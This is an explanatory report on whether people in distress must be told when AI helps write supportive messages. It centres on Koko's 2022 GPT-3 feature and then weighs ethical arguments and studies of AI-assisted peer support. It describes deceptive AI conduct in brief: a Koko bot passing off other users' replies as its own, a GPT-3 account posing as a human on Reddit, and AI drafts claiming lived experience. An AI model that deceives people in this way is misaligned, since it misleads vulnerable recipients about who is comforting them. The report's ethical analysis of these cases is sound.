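# Disclosing AI Involvement in Emotional Support for People in Distress

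## The Koko experiment and the question it raised

People in distress often seek comfort from strangers, such as volunteers on peer-support apps, crisis line counsellors and therapists who answer by text message. These helpers can ask a language model, an AI system that generates text, to draft a message, then send it with few or no changes. The recipient may be unable to tell from the words alone that AI was involved. Ethicists, clinicians and the people who run these services disagree about whether anyone must tell them. Some think the recipient should always know. Others think it is acceptable not to disclose AI involvement if the help is good and a human takes responsibility for it. A middle position is to get people's agreement in advance that AI may take part, and then leave individual messages unmarked.

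The disagreement came to wide notice in January 2023, after a badly worded tweet about a feature that Koko, a small nonprofit, had run for a few days.

### A few days in October 2022

Shay (2026), in *Opening a door to mental-health help online*, traces the nonprofit Koko to co-founder Rob Morris's doctoral work at the MIT Media Lab. Koko offers peer support, which means emotional help from ordinary people who are not acting as therapists. A user describes a stressful situation to a chatbot called Koko Bot, which passes the text anonymously to another user and brings back that person's one short reply. The two users do not converse further. Morris, Kouddous and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications*, reported that Koko capped replies at 600 characters and that they averaged about 223. The recipient rates the reply "good",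 "ok" or "bad".

In October 2022, Koko began offering its helpers AI-written replies. On the chat platform Discord, they could write a reply themselves or write it "With Koko", according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the AI-education company DeepLearning.AI. The second option used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to write a complete reply that the helper could send, edit or discard.

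On Friday 6 January 2023, Morris announced the results on Twitter. Koko had "provided mental health support to about 4,000 people" using GPT-3, in about 30,000 messages. Recipients had rated the AI-composed, human-supervised messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times had halved, to well under a minute. Yet Koko had withdrawn the feature, and Morris's explanation caused the controversy. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quoted him as writing that the approach had stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". He added that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty."

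Koko's figures are less certain than they appear. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* interprets the 30,000 as the number of AI-assisted messages that helpers sent. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says Koko offered the AI option on 30,000 posts and helpers accepted it about half the time, which would leave some 15,000 messages with AI text. Because helpers chose when to use the tool, the comparison of ratings may also reflect which helpers chose it, or for which posts. Morris gave a significance level (p < .001), which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference but does not show how large the difference was. The three-point rating is also a crude measure of felt empathy, meaning how understood, cared for or heard a recipient reports feeling. Morris and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that Koko would need further measures to find out whether users found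 replies empathic in the researchers' usual sense. Morris told Vice that Koko had no plan to publish the 2022 test, so outsiders cannot settle these points.

### Who learned what

Most readers took "people" to mean the recipients. On that reading, Koko had let thousands of distressed users believe that a human had written to them, then watched them react badly when they learned the truth. Edwards wrote in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that people rated the replies highly until they found out. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that Koko had apparently not alerted users beforehand.

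Morris began to correct the story the next day. In follow-up tweets quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Furor over use of ChatGPT in mental healthcare* (2023), he said that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge, that the feature was "opt-in", and that "everyone knew about the feature" while it was live. He told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the arrangement when users signed up and that each AI-assisted reply was labelled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Koko's statement, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), also said that recipients were told every time the bot had contributed to a reply. New Scientist revised *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) to include his account.

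Sources disagree about who "learned" of the machine's involvement. Gizmodo reports that Morris meant himself and his team. NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023) reports that he meant the peer supporters. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* still says that recipients rated the messages lower once they discovered the machine's part in them.

These versions cannot all be right, and Gizmodo's fits the other evidence best. If every AI-assisted reply carried the note from the first day, the recipients who gave the high ratings had the note in front of them, and no later moment of discovery could have changed their minds. The helpers make poor candidates too, since each of them had to choose the AI's help before it wrote a word. Morris, on the other hand, described his own change of heart more than once. He told Vice that "at least to me" the largely unedited messages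 became recognisable over time. In Fast Company Middle East's *People are using AI for therapy* he admitted that he "misspoke" in the thread and said of reading such messages, "I don't feel supported." He told Gizmodo they were well written but "sort of formulaic". (Researchers have since noticed the same pairing: *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) takes its title from it.)

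Koko is not known to have measured anything in 2022 that supports the lesson many people drew from it, that recipients turn against a comforting message once they learn a machine helped write it. If Morris's corrected account is accurate, the test mildly suggests the opposite, because recipients preferred messages that carried an AI note. Controlled experiments on such notes are separate evidence, and Koko's own, from 2018, found that people responded less favorably to messages attributed to a machine.

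It is harder to say how much the note told recipients. In *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, John Grohol (2023) called it cryptic and asked how anyone could opt out of such a "collaboration". Morris answered that users dealt with Koko Bot all the time and had met the idea at sign-up. But that familiarity could also mislead them, because Koko Bot had delivered every message on the service for years. When Vice's reporter tried Koko in January 2023, the bot also gave helpers stock openings such as "I've been there", to which they added a few sentences. A recipient who knew that the bot delivered messages or supplied prompts could read "in collaboration with Koko Bot" without suspecting that a language model had composed every line.

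Koko's introduction on Discord also suggested that the support came from people. When Vice and Edwards saw it in January 2023, it promised "real people who truly get you" and described them as "just people like you".

Morris's case is stronger for users who also helped others. While people waited for a reply, Koko asked them to answer someone else's post, so many users were both recipients and helpers in the same sitting. Anyone who helped on Discord during those few days would have seen the "With Koko" option and could have guessed what the note meant, but a person who only asked for help would not have had that clue. "Opt-in" also describes only the helper's choice, since the recipient got whatever the helper had chosen.

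### The critics and the word "exempt"

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, called it "grossly unethical" to use the technology without informing users, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology. That criticism is much weaker if the note did inform users, which is disputed. His other criticisms do not depend on that dispute. He said that no psychiatric or psychological body had verified the method or set out its risks, and that experiments on people with mental illness need close review by an ethics committee before, during and after.

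John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone who uses technology outside the standard of care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose what you're doing", because people who seek emergency or peer support are vulnerable. A brief note would be unlikely to meet that standard. Luke Stark, who teaches information and media studies at Western University in Ontario, objected in Vice to deceiving research participants without good reason. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised a problem that disclosure alone would not solve. She asked who would be responsible if the AI suggested something harmful and a volunteer sent it, and whether Koko was shifting that responsibility onto the volunteers who chose the tool.

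Camille Nebeker, who studies the ethics of digital health research at the University of California San Diego, has argued that research consent in general "should be a conversation, not a transaction". By that standard, a line of text at sign-up or under a message is not enough, even if it is accurate.

Morris replied that the work was "exempt". Under US research rules, certain kinds of low-risk study are exempt from some of the usual requirements, including the full form of informed consent (agreement given after a person has heard what a reasonable person would need to know to decide). Koko was not a university, and Morris described the test as a product feature. He said it would have counted as exempt if it had been a university study, because everyone consents to use the service, the feature added no risk and involved no deception, and Koko collects no names, email addresses or phone numbers.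 He added that earlier and more complex Koko studies had received that status.

No institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews US research on people before it starts, reviewed the 2022 test. Whether one should have depends on research rules, not on how the tweet was worded. Koko promised in its statement that its clinical advisory board would discuss IRB approval for future work. Morris, who told Gizmodo he had posted the thread to be transparent, said he should not have tried to discuss the matter on Twitter. Koko still carries brief anonymous messages between young people, and Shay mentions an external ethics advisory board.

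### Five ways AI can enter the exchange

Imprecise terms confused the argument over Koko. Critics described chatbots counselling patients, while Morris described volunteers using a writing aid, and both could cite the same feature as support. Five arrangements need separate names because they differ in who writes the words and what the recipient believes about those words.

With a **declared chatbot**, the recipient knows they are talking to software. Popular Science gives the example of Woebot, whose users learned at the outset that they would be talking to a chatbot. The online therapy company Talkspace launched another, called Tee, in June 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes the company as saying, "It's not a clinician." The label can still be unclear. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five popular characters with the title "therapist" or "psychiatrist"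 on Character.AI, a platform for conversation with artificial characters.

A disguised chatbot is software that its operator passes off as a person. International Business Times' *Bot developed using OpenAI GPT-3 poses as human on Reddit* describes an account called "thegentlemetre" that answered questions on general forums and received upvotes until a software engineer wondered how anyone could write such long posts so quickly. Koko's users never dealt with a disguised chatbot, although many outraged critics assumed they had.

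Koko offered an **AI draft under a human's name**, in which the AI writes the message and a person approves it, with or without changes. Interest in such tools has continued since the scandal. *PeerPen* (2026), for example, concerns AI-assisted writing for online peer support.

In an **AI edit of a human's text**, the helper writes first and the machine then suggests improvements. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) studied this kind of help among supporters on the peer-support platform TalkLife.

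Finally, AI may do **background work** such as notes, summaries or training, while every word the recipient hears comes from a person. In a radio report, Noguchi (2023) described AI that might keep detailed notes on a patient's tone or behaviour in therapy sessions. Patients can also use AI this way themselves. Dan Shipper, a newsletter executive interviewed by Fast Company Middle East, records his sessions, has an AI summarise them, and goes over the summaries with his therapist.

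In this report, **co-written messages** include both those an AI drafted and those an AI revised, because a human approves or edits both before sending them. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Koko's helpers could send GPT-3's text unchanged or rewrite it completely, and the recipient saw the same note either way. Grohol pointed out that Morris never said how many replies the helpers had edited significantly. Without that figure, nobody can tell how often "supervised by humans" meant more than clicking to send.

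### Deceiving, withholding and telling

Deceiving someone means causing them to hold a false belief, through either a false statement or a misleading setting. Concealment is narrower and means withholding a fact without stating anything false. It becomes deceptive when the setting implies the opposite of the hidden fact.

Koko's history includes a clear case of deception by statement, though the deception was unexpectedly that a bot passed off human writing as its own. In August and September 2016, Koko Bot told users that it might have an idea that could help, then showed them replies that other users had written to similar posts. Morris and colleagues say plainly that Koko did not tell users where the replies came from. Reusing replies caused trouble when they contained personal history, because a statement about struggling with an eating disorder may be true of the peer who wrote it but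 is false when a bot presents it as its own.

The problem comes up again when a machine drafts for a human. A draft that includes "I've been there" becomes a claim about the helper's life when the helper sends it. If the helper has not been there, the recipient believes something untrue, and a note about Koko Bot does not correct it. Morris came close to this point in his thread when he wrote that machines lack lived experience, so "I understand" sounds inauthentic coming from them.

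Suppose Koko had sent GPT-3's drafts without the note and without any explanation at sign-up. This would have been **undisclosed AI involvement**, in which AI writes all or part of the support and nobody tells the recipient. Koko would not have said anything false about who wrote the replies, but its silence would have been deceptive, because it had promised real people and recipients would naturally have assumed that a person had written the reply. The same unmarked message would mislead far fewer people on a service that advertised AI-assisted replies.

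Koko says it told recipients about the AI in two ways. The explanation at sign-up was a **general notice**, a statement that AI may be used somewhere in the service. The words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" were a **message label**, a mark on a particular message. People see a general notice once, possibly long before a given reply arrives, and they can't tell from it which messages involved AI. A label identifies those messages, but it intrudes while someone is reading words of comfort.

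The evidence that Koko used the label is fairly good, though it comes from Koko. The evidence for the notice is weaker, because Gizmodo and Vice report Morris's assurance that Koko explained the bot's role at sign-up but do not give the wording. The label's placement also matters. According to Fast Company Middle East, recipients saw the message "Someone replied to you, cowritten by Koko bot," which suggests that they could learn of the AI before they read the reply. Morris told Vice that recipients "could decide to read or not", a choice they would not have if the label appeared only at the foot of the message.

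### How common AI support has become

In 2022, someone who received a kind message from a stranger had little reason to suspect that an AI had helped write it, but that has changed. In April 2024, researchers screened 4,387 people for *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, and 458 of them (about 10%) said they used AI for emotional or mental-health needs. The sample leaned towards people who already used ChatGPT, so the share in the general population was probably lower.

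Young people are further along in using chatbots. STAT's *I spent two hours telling a chatbot about mental health problems* (2025) cites a study in which nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion, though trying one does not necessarily mean seeking comfort from it. Morris told Kantor in an October 2025 interview, *We have to reach young people where they are* (2025), that more young people were turning to AI for emotional support and that Koko was starting partnerships with makers of companion chatbots.

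In a 2026 survey of university students, *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* found that 58.4% would feel comfortable discussing their problems with an AI therapist, but 55.0% would rather talk to a real person. Some students must have agreed with both statements, and they have a reason to want to know whether a person or an AI is answering.

All of these figures describe people who knew, or were asked to imagine, that they were dealing with AI. They leave out people who received AI-generated text from a human helper and never found out, and a survey of recipients cannot count them.

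## The case for always telling people

The view that recipients should always know about AI involvement has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version forbids denying the AI's part when a recipient asks, so a helper who sent an AI-drafted message may not simply say yes to "Did you write this yourself?" The strong version requires the helper or the service to disclose it every time, even if nobody asks. *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* sets out a strong rule that clinicians must tell clients whenever they use AI in treatment, explain its capabilities and limits, and let clients opt out.

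A rule against denying AI involvement when asked is easy to accept, but it covers few cases because a recipient who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. Suppose a recipient writes, "Thank you for taking the time to write this," and a helper who spent four seconds approving an AI draft replies, "You're welcome." The helper hasn't denied using AI, but the reply makes the recipient more confident that the helper wrote the message.

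### Is silence as bad as a false answer?

Philosophers have long disputed whether lying is worse than misleading someone without saying anything false. Berstler argues in *What's the Good of Language?* that it is. Words keep their meanings because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness, and everyone who benefits from the convention owes it to the others to follow it. A liar breaks the convention and so treats other speakers unfairly, but someone who only misleads does not. On this view, a helper who falsely says "yes, I wrote it" commits a wrong that a silent helper avoids.

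Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that, all else being equal, misleading is no better than lying, so someone who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, takes her reasoning to be that the two acts share a motive and an outcome, and that the difference in method matters no more than the difference between a gun and a dagger. *Better lie* goes further and claims that deliberate misleading is generally worse than lying, because the misleader exploits the listener's willingness to infer, in good faith, more than the words state. Someone who reads a warm message with no AI label on a service that promises real people makes that kind of inference when they assume a person wrote it.

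Ordinary judgment is closer to Saul's view than to Berstler's. *Is lying morally different from misleading?* reports that 761 participants, given ten matched cases, largely judged lying and misleading to be morally equal and equally damaging to future trust. A clear majority would still rather mislead than lie if they had to deceive someone. So helpers may well be comfortable with the weak rule, but recipients who learn the truth are little consoled that nobody technically lied.

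If Saul is right, the weak version is unstable, because whatever makes the false "yes" wrong also makes it wrong to stay silent in order to produce the same belief. But not every silence has that purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, many philosophers count an act as deception only if it is intentional, and some distinguish leaving a person mistaken from leaving them "in the dark", with no belief either way. A volunteer who clicks a button for help with wording may not intend to fool anyone. The people who run the service are more plausibly responsible, since they decide whether to label messages and can foresee what recipients will assume.

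Barber places dishonesty between lying and deception in general, defining it as expressing something one knows to be untrue, whether or not one says it outright. Telling a neighbour "I never realised we have foxes" when there are none is dishonest. Scattering the neighbour's rubbish at night to suggest foxes is deceptive, but it expresses nothing. By this definition, a helper who sends an AI's untrue "I've been there" is dishonest. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) describes how AI produces the language of self-disclosure with no experience behind it. An unmarked "That sounds exhausting" makes no claim about its author, so it may deceive without being dishonest in Barber's sense. Condemning silence in that case requires showing why a false belief about who wrote the message matters, and there are four main arguments that it does.

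### The recipient asked for a person

- Someone who turns to a volunteer or counsellor wants another person's attention as well as useful words.
- If an AI writes the reply and nobody says so, the recipient wrongly believes that they received that attention.
- It is wrong to leave people with a false belief about the very thing they came for, especially when a sentence would correct it.
- Therefore, the helper or the service must tell them.

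Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has explained why a person's attention might matter so much. The Koko controversy drew her to the subject, according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026). *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) starts from what she calls the artificial-empathy paradox: people respond well to AI's empathic words until they learn that AI wrote them. She offers two explanations. The first is that nobody can feel that a machine shares their pain. The second is that people have limited time and emotional energy, so when someone gives you some of theirs, you learn that you matter to them. Software can produce the same sentence for a million people without giving up either. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote her argument that "AI entails no emotional or time cost" and so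 cannot indicate that the recipient has "any unique importance".

On Perry's account, undisclosed AI resembles counterfeit money. The recipient reads a sign of effort and concludes that somebody made the effort.

Tagesson and Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University, are unconvinced. They argue that a recipient's attitude cannot settle what empathy is worth, because a parent's empathy has value whether or not the child believes in it. Attitudes towards AI also change. In an experiment they cite, people who believed that a chatbot had caring motives found it more empathetic. They also doubt that scarcity matters, since people who came to see empathy as unlimited became more empathic, and recipients would be unlikely to think that empathy less genuine as a result.

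These are good objections to Perry's claim that AI can never offer real empathy. They weaken the case for disclosure much less, because that case depends only on what recipients want and believe now. If people stop caring whether a machine wrote the messages that comfort them, telling them will have almost no downside.

Perry's account fits some services better than others. She says that unexpected kindness from a colleague or neighbour can signal a closer relationship to come. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, similarly says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that empathy builds relationships people can turn to later. An anonymous stranger who sends one short reply through Koko offers no such future, and the recipient can infer only that somebody stopped to answer. A person in therapy for months could be mistaken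 about far more.

The argument weakens when a human has really worked on the message. Suppose a helper reads the post twice, asks for a draft, throws half of it away and sends the rest because it says what they wanted to say. The recipient believes that a person paid attention to them, and that is true. They may also believe that the person found all the words, which is false but matters less. Few people feel cheated by a printed condolence card. (Everyone can see that the sender did not write the verse, of course, which is the defender's point.)

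The peer supporters interviewed for *PeerPen* made a similar distinction. Those who wrote first and then let the AI suggest changes tended to feel that the reply was theirs, while some who started from an AI draft felt like proofreaders. One worried that the tool removed the work of imagining how the other person would want to be treated. If so, an AI draft can reduce the attention a supporter gives the other person as well as the typing. Morris reported that Koko's replies took well under a minute, which is long enough to read a short post and approve a short draft but leaves little time for thought.

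The argument for disclosure is therefore strongest for replies approved with one click and weakest for carefully edited ones. Defenders of always disclosing can reply that recipients cannot tell which kind they received, so a rule must cover every AI draft. That is a reasonable ground for a broad rule, but a crude label can also mislead. Labelling a message "AI-assisted" may persuade the recipient that nobody worked hard on it, even when someone did. If the aim is to prevent false beliefs, the label has to be accurate. *PeerPen* suggests distinguishing AI-generated, AI-revised and lightly assisted replies.

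### Choosing whom to confide in

- People are entitled to decide who hears about their troubles and who answers.
- They cannot decide this without knowing who, or what, takes part.
- The helper or service knows about the AI, and the recipient usually cannot find out by reading.
- Therefore, the helper or service must tell them.

This argument holds even if AI support is no worse than human support, because some people would still choose differently if they knew AI was involved. A student interviewed for *I Don’t Trust AI*, a study of college-aged counselling clients, said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in or around her sessions. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot “Friend” Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025) describes one of Perry's experiments, in which 40 percent of people would wait for a human reply while the rest preferred an immediate one from a chatbot. Because people differ,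 a service cannot make the right choice for everyone.

The argument also affects when to tell people. Someone who does not want an AI to process their story needs to know before they post, because a label on the reply comes after they have told it. *PeerPen* proposes a setting that would let people seeking support say whether they accept co-written replies. That would protect their choice better than any label, and it might not require a label on each message.

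*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) defines hidden AI very broadly, including automated note-takers and Grammarly-style editors when psychologists do not disclose them. Van Zyl's concern is partly privacy, since most of these tools send sensitive clinical data to outside servers. That is a good reason to tell clients where their data goes, but correcting a comma does not change who comforted them. A spelling checker that runs on the helper's own computer neither sends the recipient's story elsewhere nor shapes the answer.

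Supervisors are a harder case for those who favour always disclosing AI involvement, because they may also suggest what a counsellor says, and helpers aren't expected to announce it. A defender of disclosure can reply that people who contact a crisis line can reasonably assume that its staff have training and supervision, and that the supervisor is another person with duties of confidentiality and care. The scripts that some crisis services give their counsellors are closer to AI drafts, since the helper borrows words that someone else wrote for nobody in particular. A consistent defender should therefore object to a scripted "I know exactly how you feel" from a counsellor who doesn't.

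On this argument, helpers should disclose a tool when it shapes what the message conveys, such as its sympathy, advice or claims about the helper, and when recipients would not already expect it. They need not disclose a tool that only corrects spelling, but they should disclose one that adds a validating sentence, even if they wrote everything else, because the added sympathy is part of what the recipient came for. Software that softens a blunt phrase is a less clear case because it changes both style and substance. If most people come to assume that comforting messages begin as AI drafts, undisclosed AI use will mislead fewer of them, and this argument for disclosure will weaken.

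### Distress and the burden of asking

- People in distress are less likely than others to notice or question a substitution.
- A protection that works only for those who ask will fail many of the people who most need it.
- Helpers and services know this, and they hold the missing fact.
- Therefore, they must volunteer it and not wait for a question.

Of the four arguments, this one gives the best reason to adopt the strong version rather than the weak one. A rule that only forbids false denials leaves it to the person to ask, and that person may be frightened, exhausted or grateful that anyone replied.

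Its first premise needs qualifying, because research that *PeerPen* reviews indicates that people in general are unreliable at telling AI-written language from human writing, so distress is not needed to explain why recipients fail to notice. Distress plausibly makes people less inclined to question a kind message and makes being wrong about it more harmful. That is a reasonable assumption, but it rests more on common experience than on measurements of distressed readers. Distress also varies, and someone upset about an exam can weigh a disclosure of AI involvement more easily than someone who is thinking of suicide.

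When distress is severe, the argument for disclosure may favor something other than a label on the reply. A *PeerPen* participant imagined a suicidal person discovering that a responder "can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment", and thought this might be worse than getting no reply. If that guess is right, labeling the reply as AI-assisted would cause the same hurt. It would be safer to tell people before a crisis, or to keep AI drafts away from the most serious posts, an option *PeerPen* says communities might choose.

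### Trust that belongs to everyone

- A recipient cannot check a stranger's sincerity, so they rely on their trust in the service's helpers as a group.
- If some helpers hide AI drafts, recipients who suspect it will doubt all the others, including those who write every word.
- The other helpers and recipients did not agree to bear that cost.
- Therefore, no helper or service may hide AI's part.

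The philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying* is a well-known source for the idea that trust is common property. In a line quoted by Time, it treats trust as "a social good to be protected", like air or water. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* explains that her strong presumption against lying rests on a thought experiment about a world where people do not usually tell the truth, so nobody can trust anything they hear or read. Van Zyl applies a similar concern to psychologists, warning that routine hidden use of AI could build deception into the profession and harm public trust in it.

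Participants in the *PeerPen* study predicted that once AI writing tools became common in peer support, readers would doubt human-written replies too, a problem the paper calls "authorship spillover". One imagined a recipient wondering, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The prediction comes from 15 people who each spent about an hour with a tool, mostly in the role of helper. It may understate the problem, since some of the community members most sceptical of AI declined to take part.

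A helper who passes off AI drafts as personal replies takes advantage of a reputation that other helpers earned by writing their own, even if nobody finds out. A critic can object that a secret nobody discovers doesn't reduce trust. Barber considers a similar objection about lying, since a skilled liar whom nobody catches seems to do less harm than a clumsy one. He answers that lying is wrong because it abuses a shared practice, whether or not the practice suffers visible damage.

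A harder objection is that spillover comes from the existence of the tools and not from silence about them. One participant thought readers would start to doubt every comment once they knew such a tool was available. No single service can undo that knowledge, but if it labels every AI-drafted reply, an unmarked reply is evidence that a person wrote it. A general notice casts the same doubt on every message. This is the best reason for telling people each time rather than once. It depends on compliance, however, because a volunteer can paste text from a chatbot in another window. On a service that promises labels, that unmarked reply would be more misleading than it would be without the promise.

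### When the hidden help works

Even if the messages help people, that benefit does not by itself justify deceiving them. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), by Dartmouth College psychologist Mark Thornton, compares empathic AI to a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify adopting it. A doctor who presents a sugar pill as medicine may relieve a patient's pain. That relief matters, but it depends on a belief the doctor knows is false, and the patient never agreed to that kind of treatment.

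Thornton discusses the use of AI for empathy in general, including by people who know they are using AI. The placebo comparison fits undisclosed AI involvement even better, because the recipient is wrong about what they have received, as with a secret placebo.

The fit is still imperfect. A sugar pill contains no active ingredient, whereas an AI draft may offer a sound suggestion or an apt phrase that would help whoever wrote it. Thornton himself has an explanation for the quality of AI's words. He calls it a "wisdom of the crowd" effect: a model trained on the writing of countless people smooths out individual mistakes, much as the average of several hundred guesses at a livestock fair in 1906 came close to an ox's true weight. That part of the benefit needs no false belief. The placebo objection applies to the rest, the comfort that comes from thinking that a particular person cared. (Even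 there, honesty may not destroy everything, as trials of openly given placebos suggest.)

This makes silence awkward to defend. If most of the benefit comes from good wording and advice, recipients should lose little when they are told about the AI. If most of it comes from believing that a person cared, they may lose a lot, but then the service comforts them mainly through a mistaken belief. A defender of silence can accept this and argue that relief for someone in acute distress is worth it. Thornton's cautious "may not justify" does not rule that out. He also does not reject AI that assists human helpers, and told the Association for Psychological Science that the ideal is a tool "to empower people rather than to replace people".

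## The case for allowing undisclosed AI help

People who defend silence about AI make two separate arguments. The benefit argument is that faster and better help is worth the risk that recipients will be wrong about who wrote to them. The tool argument is that there is nothing to disclose, because a helper who reads, corrects and sends a draft is its author. If a volunteer sends an excellent draft unread, someone persuaded only by the tool argument should object strongly, but the benefit argument gives no reason to object.

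### Better help for more people

The benefit argument starts with the people who get no reply. Helplines have too little capacity, and many callers give up before they get help, according to *When AI Listens First* (2026). *PeerPen* notes that many members of volunteer forums want to help but stay silent because they can't find the words. Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) say in *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* that online cognitive behavioural therapy works, but that the time therapists spend reading and answering messages limits how many patients it reaches.

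AI drafts could ease these shortages. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied an Indian WhatsApp crisis hotline where counsellors can ask an AI "copilot" for a draft reply. About 80% of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey said it made them more efficient. The drafts may also be better than what a tired or untrained person would write. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o than after replies from human experts or non-experts, and those who felt more heard also felt more able to cope.

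Disclosure may reduce this comfort. *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people rate a text as less empathic when they believe AI wrote it. If someone posts about a panic attack at three in the morning, a volunteer might send a good reply in thirty seconds with AI's help, a clumsier one in ten minutes without it, or none at all. A defender of nondisclosure would argue that labeling the good reply does nothing for the recipient that night except make it less comforting. On this view, requiring the label protects the helper's conscience but leaves the recipient worse off.

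### What the praise of empathic AI covers

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024), a short essay by three psychologists and a philosopher, supports the benefit argument. They set aside whether a machine can truly empathise and ask how its expressions of empathy make recipients feel. They argue that human welfare could improve if more people feel heard and cared for.

The essay also lists weaknesses of human empathy. People avoid empathising with strangers, tire of empathising, favour their own group, and bend the rules of fairness for those they pity. Its writers found none of these habits when they tested ChatGPT. They admit that the early evidence came mostly from third parties, such as health professionals who compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to questions from a medical forum, and call for research on the people who receive the support.

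If the recipient's feelings are what count, disclosing the AI may seem unnecessary. Inzlicht and colleagues reject that conclusion, writing that "Deploying empathic AI without transparency is dishonest and manipulative" and that technologies should not rely on human naivety to work.

They also question whether learning that support came from AI takes away its comfort. People become absorbed in fictional television characters, and some users of the companion chatbot Replika feel deep affection for a partner they know is software. They cite Gizmodo's report on Koko when asking whether people will reject empathy once they know it comes from AI, but leave the question open.

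Defenders of undisclosed AI help can therefore use this account of why comfort matters, but they must also argue that a good enough feeling can justify the false belief that helps produce it, a claim the account's proponents reject.

### Do AI suggestions improve what helpers send?

The benefit argument also depends on evidence that AI improves human helpers' replies, which is a different question from whether a chatbot writes well alone. The main historical evidence is a trial of a writing assistant called HAILEY, which Ashish Sharma and colleagues published in 2023 as *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*.

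In 2021 the researchers recruited 300 peer supporters from TalkLife and randomly assigned 139 to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Everyone first received a short lesson in empathy, then answered ten real posts from the platform. Participants with HAILEY could ask for feedback on a draft reply and receive sentences to insert or replacements for their own. For example, HAILEY might suggest changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!"

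A computer model then scored the empathy expressed in each reply from 0 to 6. Replies averaged 1.48 without HAILEY and 1.77 with it, a gain of 19.6%. Other TalkLife users judged the AI-assisted replies more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted ones 37% of the time, and rated the rest equal. Scores rose about 39% among supporters who said they found such replies hard to write, and 12% among the others.

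The gain from HAILEY is real but starts from a low base, and the averages with and without it are both in the bottom third of the scale. The unassisted replies scored well above the 1.11 average for the replies that the same posts had originally received on TalkLife. The short lesson and the kind of person who volunteers for a study may each explain part of that difference, which is larger than the gain from HAILEY. A service that wants kinder replies might gain as much from training its volunteers, and it would then have no AI help to disclose.

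Participants in the trial wrote their replies outside the live TalkLife app, although an essay from the Social Science Research Council describes the researchers as revising messages on it. The researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm. They measured the empathy expressed in each reply but did not ask the people who wrote the posts whether they felt understood. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI can help volunteers write more empathetic replies, but it doesn't show how those replies affect people in distress.

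Later studies have tested AI help in conditions closer to working services, with mixed results. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, by Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on the live chat service of the Dutch suicide helpline. The tool searched past chats that help-seekers had rated well, then showed the counsellor five replies from similar moments. The 27 counsellors with the tool rated their ability to handle difficult situations at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for the 21 without it, a difference chance could easily explain. Response times were about 44 seconds with the tool and 47 without, which was also not a significant difference.

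Counsellors often opened the tool at a poor moment, sometimes after they had answered. When they used it at the right time, it offered something usable in 53 of 64 cases. The researchers planned for 74 participants but got 48, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

Counsellors at the Indian hotline were much more enthusiastic. Nearly all of those surveyed called the copilot helpful, and 79% said it reduced their stress. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the same hotline in which the copilot improved counselling on 23 measures of quality, but they did not measure how clients fared. Other researchers have used stand-ins instead of real clients. In *CAIA in Practice* (2026), 34 professional counsellors exchanged messages with students who played people seeking help. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), 12 peer supporters chatted with an AI playing a distressed client,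 and six mental-health professionals who reviewed the chats disagreed with the supporters about the interactions.

There is fair evidence that AI changes what helpers write and how they feel about the work. The benefit argument depends on people in distress ending up better off, and there is much less evidence of that.

### What secrecy adds to the benefit

Even if the help works, a service can often get much of the gain without hiding anything, by using AI to train volunteers who then write every message themselves. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles. Participants reported feeling empathy but routinely failed to express it. Personal feedback from an AI coach improved their expression considerably, without making everyone sound alike.

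Coaching needs careful design. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomised study of 94 novice counsellors, those who practised on simulated patients without feedback became less empathic (d = −0.52, a medium-sized effect). Structured AI feedback prevented the decline. Coaching also does little for speed because volunteers still have to type their replies, so the benefit argument for letting AI help write them still has some weight on a service with a long queue.

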